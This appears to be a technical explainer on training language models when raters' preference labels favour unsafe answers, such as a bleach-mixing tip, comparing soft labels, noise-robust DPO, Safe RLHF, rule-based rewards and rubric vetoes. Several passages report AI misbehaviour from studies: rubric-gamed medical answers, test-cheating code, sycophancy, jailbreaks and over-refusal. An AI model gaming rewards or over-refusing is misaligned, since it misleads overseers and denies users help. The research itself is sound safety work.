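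Tuning the weight in the usual way, by picking the value that best predicts held-back comparisons, won't help. The held-back labels come from the same raters, and scores learned at full weight predict those raters best. A developer who tunes on these labels will therefore usually conclude that the contradicting labels need no treatment. The test pairs have to come from another source, such as experts who write them from known facts.

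Even at a weight of 0.2, a contradicting label trains the model to prefer the dangerous tip, only less strongly. If a hazard appears in a few comparisons and nearly all of them are mislabelled, no positive weight will make the model learn the right answer from them.

### Soft labels

A soft label, with its coefficients of 1 − q and q, can change the direction. Here q is the developer's estimate of the probability that a contradicting label is wrong. The push that such a label exerts against the safe answer is

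σ(lead of the safe answer) − q

Training lowers the safe answer's lead when the model's predicted probability of choosing that answer is above q, and raises the lead when the probability is below q. The lead stops changing when the probability equals q, which at q = 0.5 means the two answers are level.

A soft label of 0.5 trains the model to treat the toxic recipe and the safe advice as equally good, even if the developer meant it as "I don't know". Suppose the model has learned from other topics to score the safe advice 3 points higher, which means a 95% chance of choosing it. A discarded label has no effect on that lead. A soft label of 0.5 pushes against it with a strength of 0.45, compared with 0.95 for an untreated contradicting label and 0.19 for one weighted at 0.2. The soft label helps only when the toxic recipe is ahead.

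*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) criticises conservative DPO for this and proposes multiplying the score gap inside the loss by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the recorded preference is right. At p = 0.5 this factor is zero, so the pair no longer affects training.

If the checker's flags are the only evidence, q should equal their precision. For the earlier checker, that was 38%, 77% or 98%, depending on how common contradicting labels were.

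| q | Case A: lead of the safe tip | Case B: lead of the safe tip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.77 | 2.60 | 1.83 |
| 0.98 | 5.11 | 4.41 |

The safe tip leads in case B even at q = 0.38, when the developer thinks the flagged labels are probably right, and it would lead at any q above 0.17. The calculation allows for error in the 600 votes for the dangerous tip but not in the 400 against it, so, like discarding, it favours the checker. A consistent developer would reason that if the checker is wrong about this pair, the 400 votes are the mistaken ones. Giving them a probability of error of 1 − q makes the lead ln(q / (1 − q)) in both cases. The raters' votes then cancel out, and the result depends only on the checker's confidence.

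Developers can also take q from other models. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turned the average score gap from their ten reward models on HH-RLHF into a soft label for each pair. In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The reward models scored the advice 5.86 points higher, which makes q 99.7% and almost completely reverses the label. In another pair, two nearly identical questions about a running routine differ by 0.003 points, so q is almost 50%. The method catches lapses like the first well, but it doesn't catch mistakes that most raters share, because the reward models were trained on the same raters' labels.

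Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, based the soft label on safety alone. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to separate safe from unsafe answers, and used the difference in safety scores as the confidence in each preference. On average across three sets of dangerous prompts and two judges, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with their full method gave unsafe answers 21.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% after ordinary DPO. For a Qwen model of similar size, the rate fell from 10.8% to 5.9%. Most of the Llama improvement came from new comparisons that Deng and colleagues generated and ranked with the same classifiers. Ordinary DPO on those comparisons lowered the rate to 22.8%, so the soft labels account for about 1.4 points of the improvement.

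### Estimating a flip rate for each label

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replaced the single flip rate with one for each comparison. Their method, FA-DPO, trains a small model to predict the probability of a flip from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the language model scores them. It then puts this probability, ε, inside the logarithm:

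FA-DPO loss = −ln[ (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) ]

Here p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. FA-DPO averages two probabilities, whereas conservative DPO averages two losses. At ε = 0.5 the bracket equals one half whatever the model predicts, so the comparison has no influence. Above 0.5, the comparison pushes the model away from the recorded choice. When the model scores both responses equally, the push is 80% of its normal strength at ε = 0.1 and equally strong in the opposite direction at 0.9.

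Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, using a formula based on the same kinds of features to choose which labels to flip. They then measured how often a 1-billion-parameter model gave the higher score to the better answer in clean test pairs.

| Training data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no added flips | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
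| UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, no added flips | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH_Golden, 40% flipped | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

Robust DPO, which did well against random flips, is the worst of the four in both rows with 40% flipped. FA-DPO's performance barely drops, and it kept a large advantage on 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features, but those features could still partly describe the pattern of errors. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO's answers beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, against 67.0% for DPO, so it showed no visible gain on the errors already in the dataset.

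Two methods from 2026 use the language model's own scores during training instead of such features. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's score gap with the running average. It treats a label as clean if the model's scores strongly support it, as flipped if they strongly oppose it, and as a tie if the gap is near the average, then blends the three corresponding losses. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. Robust DPO came second, with 55.5%.

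In an ablation, Cho and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. On four benchmarks, a version that only reduced the weight of doubtful labels beat DPO 53.4% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the full method. Removing the safeguards that delay corrections until the model has learned something lowered the win rate to 48.9%, slightly worse than leaving the labels alone.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduces a more selective method, RW-DPO. It first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then gives each label a reliability between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed), where ½ means the label carries no information. A label keeps a reliability of exactly 1 if the model ranks the two answers the same way, or ranks the other answer only slightly higher. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 UltraFeedback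 comparisons and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels. They ran conservative and robust DPO with the true flip rate as an input.

| Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
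| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both newer methods hold steady as the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 30%, while DPO loses a quarter of its wins. It is less clear that they do so by finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones, and at most half of the labels it flagged were flipped. By Luo and colleagues' measure, flipped labels received no more of PLC-DPO's corrections than they would have at random. Cho and colleagues' own check was more favorable to PLC-DPO, with a corrupted pair having a higher flip score than an uncorrupted one 73% of the time when 20% of labels were corrupted. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of the benefit probably comes from keeping the model from fitting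 every label too closely.

Luo and colleagues prove that no such method can always tell from one label whether it was flipped, even if the true score gap is known. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), which is 10% for a gap of 2.2 points and 30% for a gap of 0.85. Comparisons with small gaps therefore need more raters or a checker.

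### Do random flips resemble safety errors?

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives a reason in its title to doubt that giving the labels less weight would work. A shared mistake doesn't stand out from the labels on similar pairs the way a random flip usually does.

Suppose raters always choose the more fluent answer, and that in a minority of comparisons the more fluent answer is the dangerous one. Every label then fits the rule "fluent is better". DPO learns that rule, so the trained model agrees with all the labels, and a method that relies on disagreement to identify bad labels has nothing to correct. Luo and colleagues describe this problem more generally: when label flips depend on the content of the answers, even a minority of them can pull DPO towards the wrong preference, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO result, stays near it.

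In case B the correction can make the problem worse. The trained model favours the dangerous tip, so the labels it disagrees with are the 400 that are right. A method that gave those labels a weight of 0.2 would increase the dangerous tip's lead from 0.41 to 2.0 points. The same weight, applied to the labels the checker disagrees with, put the safe tip 1.2 points ahead. RW-DPO might leave the 400 alone because the disagreement is mild, but it still wouldn't correct the other 600. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in PLC-DPO, whose scores may be misleading when the model in training and its reference model share systematic errors.

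In one set of simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the flipped labels to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the preferences each method learned and the true preferences. The angle was 0.591 for DPO, 0.566 for RW-DPO and 0.153 for a model trained on the true labels. RW-DPO had the smallest angle of the methods compared, yet it removed only about 6% of the error that correct labels would have removed. But when only labels on clear-cut comparisons were flipped, RW-DPO found 95% of them, and 91% of the labels it flagged were flipped.

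FA-DPO's success with content-dependent flips is more encouraging, but none of its features records whether an answer is dangerous. A different loss designed for noisy labels failed against the length-based flips in *Learning Where It Matters*. Success seems to depend on whether the method has an input that tracks the cause of the errors. A developer could add the checker's verdict to FA-DPO's features, but FA-DPO would still have to learn from the labels how often flagged preferences are wrong. Xu and colleagues' proof that it learns the correct flip rates assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences, which it doesn't do for a hazard that most raters misunderstand.

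A more relevant test would start with a hazard on which the labels are reliable. The developer would reverse labels where the dangerous answer is better written, until 60% of the labels on that topic are wrong, and leave the rest of the dataset unchanged. After training with each method, the developer would use expert-written pairs about the hazard to check whether the model had recovered the safe answer, since an average win rate would hardly reflect the difference.

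## Can the label be kept as evidence of taste while safety is judged separately?

A developer can keep the label and still get a safe model if safety is judged by something other than raters' taste, and that judgement is weighted heavily enough to overrule taste. In most experiments, rating and training for safety and helpfulness separately balanced them better than using a single combined judgement. The main risk is that a reward model trained on raters' tastes learns to reward the safety violation itself. Training will then favour any dangerous answer that the safety check misses.

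### What the rater may be right about

A rater who prefers the fluent bleach tip is wrong about its effects, but the tip may well be clearer, friendlier and more direct than the plain answer. Discarding or reversing the label loses that information.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those their behaviour reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs or careless thinking. True preferences are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Harsanyi argued that only true preferences should count when we ask what is good for people.

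By this standard, most votes for the bleach tip reveal only a manifest preference. In the earlier example, 480 of the 600 raters who chose it changed their minds once they learned about the gas. But many of those 480 might still say it was the better written of the two answers, so their votes may still be evidence of their taste in style.

Asking raters again is an imperfect way to separate taste from safety, because people who have just learned that a tip is poisonous may mark down everything about it. A better test is to have an expert rewrite the safe advice in the fluent style and ask the same raters to compare it with the plain version. If they prefer the fluent version, their original labels at least partly reflected the prose; otherwise, they probably liked something in the recipe, such as the promise of a stronger cleaner.

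Information doesn't remove every dangerous preference, though. A would-be bomber who learns more about explosives will still want the instructions. Harsanyi dealt with such cases by excluding antisocial preferences, such as malice, from the moral calculation. A safety constraint serves the same purpose in training, since it limits which answers are acceptable no matter how well informed the person is who wants them.

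### Sparrow's rule model

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to judge taste and safety separately, using a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies, and their choices trained a preference model. In another, they saw one of Sparrow's rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. These records trained a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation.

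Sparrow could then generate eight candidate replies and show the one with the highest combined score:

combined score = σ(preference score − average preference score) × (geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule)

The first factor converts an open-ended preference score into a number between 0 and 1 so that it can sensibly be multiplied by the second. The second factor is much weaker than a veto. Suppose that all 23 of Sparrow's rules count and a reply is 99% likely to break one of them but certain to follow the rest. The geometric mean is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82, so the violation lowers the reply's score by only 18%. If the reply's preference score were one point above average, it would still beat an average reply that follows every rule, by 0.60 to 0.50.

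During reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues instead put the two scores on a common scale and added them. Training on the preference score alone made raters like the replies much more, but made Sparrow break rules more often. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, and people who tried to make the final system break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Violations did not fall for the rule against medical advice and a few others, for which the team had collected less data. According to the paper, many of the preference raters had never done the rule task and so "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses", which is a reason to expect contradicting labels in the preference data.

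### Safe RLHF and the adjustable penalty

Sparrow's designers had to decide how much the rules should count. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, let training adjust that weight. Their method has three steps:

1. Raters mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compare the two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
2. The helpfulness labels train a reward model and the harm labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. The safety marks add a term to the cost model's loss that pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.
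3. The language model learns to maximise reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average cost is above a set limit and falls once it is below.

The second step needs the extra term because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero. Without that term, the cost model could learn that the outdoor recipe for toxic gas is less harmful than the closed-bathroom one, but not that both are unacceptable.

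When the two questions favour different answers, both labels stay in the data as the raters gave them.

After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed ones between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even moderate values, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier.

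However, the limit applies only to the average cost, so ninety answers with a cost of −1 offset ten with a cost of +9. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every answer, but found that version hard to train with. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 paper, describes two successors that tighten the constraint. One requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs. A single λ for all topics can also fail on a rare hazard. If the model is safe enough on average, λ falls, which lowers the penalty for recommending bleach and ammonia.

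### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rules don't need a large set of human safety labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They then wrote simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, refuses, or uses judgmental language. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities, together with a few that summarise how well an answer fits the policy, are the features in the total reward:

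total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

To find the weights, they generated four answers of known quality for each prompt, such as one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one that complied with a forbidden request. They chose weights that made each better answer outscore each worse one by at least one point where possible. The fit therefore produces a larger penalty when the helpfulness model scores dangerous answers more highly.

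OpenAI compared this method with training on helpfulness alone and with adding comparisons from experienced human safety raters. The first two columns show results from researchers who judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The last column shows an automatic measure on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Training | No unsafe content | No over-refusal | No unsafe content, WildChat |
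|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules avoided most of the over-refusal that came with the human data, but let through some unsafe answers that the human data had stopped. Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into a score that weights them equally, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human data. A developer who cares mainly about a known lethal hazard might weight the two columns differently.

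The first attempt with human data produced a model that scored perfectly on safety but refused every acceptable prompt in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for acceptable prompts, only a third of which included a refusal marked as a bad answer. Across the safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training set. The team fixed the problem by adding a bad refusal to the comparisons for every acceptable prompt, and the 84.7% in the table comes from the corrected data. With rules, the model loses points as soon as it refuses an acceptable request.

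The experiment only partly tests keeping contradicting labels, because OpenAI's helpfulness data contained no requests for unsafe content. Even so, the helpfulness model's score didn't separate good refusals from forbidden answers until Mu and colleagues added the rules to it. That score was still useful as a measure of taste. When they removed it on the safety prompts and trained on the rules alone, over-refusal rose slightly.

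### How large the penalty has to be

In case B of the bleach example, a reward model trained on every label scores the dangerous tip 0.41 higher than the other answer. If the two answers are equally likely at first and β, the strength of the pull towards the reference model, is 0.1, training raises the odds of the dangerous tip to e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 to 1.

Now subtract a penalty P from the dangerous tip's score. To hold it to one answer in 1,000, its odds must be 1 to 999:

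(0.41 − P) / 0.1 = −ln 999 = −6.91

P = 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10

The first part of the penalty cancels the raters' preference, and the second pushes the tip down to the target. The general formula, for answers that start out equally likely, is

penalty = lead of the dangerous answer + β × ln(odds against it that the developer wants)

When β is small, a stricter target raises the penalty only a little, and a target of one in a million requires 1.79. With β at 1, even a target of one in 1,000 requires 7.31, because the model stays closer to its starting point. Case A needs no penalty, since the safe answer's lead of 0.85 already holds the dangerous tip to about one in 5,000. OpenAI's one-point margin would require a penalty of 1.41 in case B. In Safe RLHF, if the dangerous tip had a cost of 1 and the safe one a cost of −1, λ would have to reach 0.55.

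A penalty large enough for the typical dangerous answer may be too small for an unusually appealing one. The table compares a penalty of 1.10 with a hard veto, which rules out every flagged answer. Each row pairs a flagged answer with one alternative that was equally likely at first.

| Flagged answer | Lead before the penalty | Share after a penalty of 1.10 | Share after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
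| Dangerous tip in case B | 0.41 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Dangerous tip with unusually good prose | 2.0 | 99.99% | 0 |
| Correct explanation of the gas, wrongly flagged | 2.2 | Over 99.99% | 0 |

The penalty lets the correct explanation through because 900 of 1,000 raters preferred it to a refusal, and it lets the well-written dangerous tip through for the same reason. No penalty would separate the last two rows, since the raters' scores for them are nearly the same. A veto stops both, so it suits a constraint based on solid chemistry and a checker that applies it accurately, while a penalty suits a rule that raters may have good reason to reject.

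Neither helps with a dangerous answer that the checker doesn't flag. Suppose the checker in case B consistently misses one in ten dangerous wordings. At the start, the model gives safe answers 50% of the time, flagged dangerous ones 45% and missed dangerous ones 5%. A veto removes the flagged answers, but training still multiplies the odds of a missed answer relative to a safe one by 58, so missed answers end up as 85% of the total. Keeping contradicting labels makes such misses more harmful than they would be if the taste model were neutral about danger.

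### Rubrics with a veto

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models with rubrics, which are checklists that a language model applies to each answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the items by importance. Its "essential" items include safety checks, and an answer that fails one "invalidates the response". But developers usually compute the reward as a weighted sum of the items, so an answer can fail an essential item and make up the points on others.

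*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how training on a weighted sum affects a small model's medical advice. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One of these was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

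Before any training, the paper also checked the incentive by editing answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same items, grouped so that all must hold | Groups rewritten with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
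| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, removing the key recommendation barely lowered the score. Grouping the same items, and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it, recovered a third of the lost quality after training. The paper's full method also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The full method raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. It still adds the groups together, and in the last column naming an item raises the score as much as removing the key recommendation lowers it.

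Other designs let one failure cancel the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by zero if an answer breaks any constraint against gaming the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives zero for one clear failure or two partial failures on essential items. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, models routinely met 10 of the 11 criteria for a task and scored zero because the one they missed was critical to safety.

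With scoring this strict, if every answer the model tries scores zero, the reward doesn't distinguish answers that nearly pass from those that fail badly. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for AI agents, is more lenient. When an answer breaks a strict rule, it applies a penalty score only to the part of the rubric that contains the rule. This keeps more information in the reward, but good scores on other parts can again make up for the violation.

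OpenAI's approach for GPT-5 lies between a penalty and a veto. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer's helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two. An answer with a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a borderline answer loses only part of its reward. In an experiment that varied only the safety training, the model trained this way was safer than the refusal-trained model on requests that could serve either good or bad ends, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

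Multiplying a dangerous answer's helpfulness score by zero only gives it a low score, so the model can still produce it. If the safe alternative is a curt refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.2, β is 0.1, and both answers start out equally likely, the dangerous answer would still appear 12% of the time. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the safe answer would have to score at least 0.69. This may be one reason to reward indirect help, as Yuan and colleagues do when an answer declines the dangerous part of a request and offers a useful alternative.

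### The same idea without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, so the safety judgement has to enter the loss itself. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, keep each label as a record of which answer was more helpful and use the two safety marks to decide how far apart training should push the answers. In the basic version of their formula, the target is 1.5 × (safety of the more helpful answer) − 0.5 × (safety of the other), with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe:

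| More helpful answer | Other answer | Target lead for the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 |
| Safe | Safe | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 |

A contradicting label thus trains the model towards the safe answer, but with a modest, finite target. This avoids the unlimited gap that discarding or reversing the label can create. Zhang and colleagues prove that the formula is equivalent to reinforcement learning on a particular product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. They would also prefer a slightly negative target when both answers are unsafe, because the more helpful of two harmful answers does more damage.

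They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using a mixture of helpfulness and safety data. It scored 95.2 for harmlessness on generated answers, compared with 39.7 for ordinary DPO, but was slightly less helpful (13.3 against 14.7). IPO, an older method that aims for the same fixed lead in every pair, scored 89.8 for harmlessness and 13.2 for helpfulness, so most of the improvement over DPO didn't require the safety-dependent targets.

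### When the taste model rewards the violation

All of these designs rely on the model learning about style from the contradicting labels. It may instead learn that dangerous content is good. If raters like the bleach tip because mixing two products sounds powerful, the taste model will learn to reward mixing products, including in answers no rater has seen.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found evidence of this in HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on its helpfulness labels, one on its harmlessness labels and one on both. They tested each on jailbreak prompts, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the combined model 25.1% and the harmlessness model 3.7%. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to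 ordinary questions. The result supports both the objection and the case for separation, because the model trained on taste judged safety at about chance, while a separate safety model did far better than the combined one.

In *BeaverTails*, a 2023 dataset that rates helpfulness and safety separately, the helpfulness model's scores were not significantly correlated with whether answers were safe, which is more reassuring. But a correlation near zero over a whole dataset can hide a strong one on a single topic, and jailbreak prompts are designed so that the harmful answer complies more fully with the request.

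A developer can test for this problem with matched answers. An expert writes two fluent tips, one safe and one dangerous, that differ only in the chemistry, then writes a second such pair in plain prose. If the taste model scores the dangerous tip higher in both styles, it has learned to reward the violation. If it scores the fluent tips higher and the chemistry doesn't affect its scores, it has learned from the labels what the developer wanted.

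### Rating attributes separately

One remedy is to have raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. When researchers inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate ratings and less than 80% of the combined ones.

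Ji and colleagues trained three models on each kind of rating. Separate ratings gave better results every time:

| Starting model | Helpfulness win rate, combined → separate | Harmlessness win rate, combined → separate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% → 87.3% | 86.1% → 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% → 87.4% | 88.6% → 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% → 87.8% | 86.8% → 92.5% |

The win rates are against the starting model. The separate ratings were also used with a different training method, Safe RLHF, which may explain part of the gain.

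Whether an answer is "helpful" is still a broad question, and a rater who thinks the mixture cleans better will count that in the answer's favour. The recipe has less influence on ratings of clarity, tone and directness. It probably still has some, because people who like one thing about an answer tend to rate the rest of it generously.

### Learning a range of scores

Many existing datasets don't record what question each rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. They prove that an ordinary reward model trained on such data ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. As a result, a rater who sees a deadly danger in an answer has no more influence than one who slightly prefers an answer's prose.

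Distributional preference learning estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn from the chosen answer's range exceeds one drawn from the rejected answer's. If raters disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's input, the range widens. The developer can then judge an answer by the low end of its range, such as the score that only 1% of its scores fall below.

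Suppose the fluent but dangerous bleach tip has an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the plain answer has an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tip ranks higher by average score, but the plain answer ranks higher at the first percentile, where it scores −0.2 and the tip scores −1.5.

In the better of the method's two versions, this cautious rule cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model favoured the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. An ordinary reward model trained on the same combined data favoured the harmful answer on 25.1%, so the new method did worse until Siththaranjan and colleagues added the rule. The rule also depends on raters disagreeing. If nearly all of them share the false belief about bleach, the dangerous tip gets a high score and a narrow range. A frank but acceptable answer that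 divides raters will also lose points.

### Stating the context in the prompt

Another remedy is to give the model an explanation for the bad examples during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then removed it when they used the model. If the prompt requests code that passes only the visible test, training on such code is less likely to teach the model to cheat when it hasn't been asked to.

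One experiment trained a model only on programs that cheated in this way. With two of the four instructions tested, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. In the experiment closest to a reward model, the model had to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores in the training data, and the pattern was reversed in the test data. Stating the pattern in the training prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost.

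For a contradicting label, the added text might say that the rater judged only the writing and didn't check whether the advice was safe. The label would still favour the same response, and the model could attribute the choice to that context. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that mix wanted and unwanted behaviour and gives the clean ones other prompts. Here, that would mean adding the text only to flagged comparisons. Flagging a comparison by mistake would probably do less harm than it does in relabelling. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they used the method on clean data, although in one case the model became worse at following instructions.

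The method is sensitive to wording. In a test on sycophancy, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond". The method also seems to hide a behaviour more than it prevents the model from learning it. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) easily brought out the bad behaviour again by telling the model that it was evil, and to some degree just by telling it that it wrote insecure code. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

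Those experiments trained on example answers to imitate, not on comparisons, so it is an open question whether a reward model or DPO would respond the same way. To test this with the matched answers described above, the developer would train with the added text, remove it, and check whether the model still favours the fluent version of each tip but no longer favours the dangerous one.
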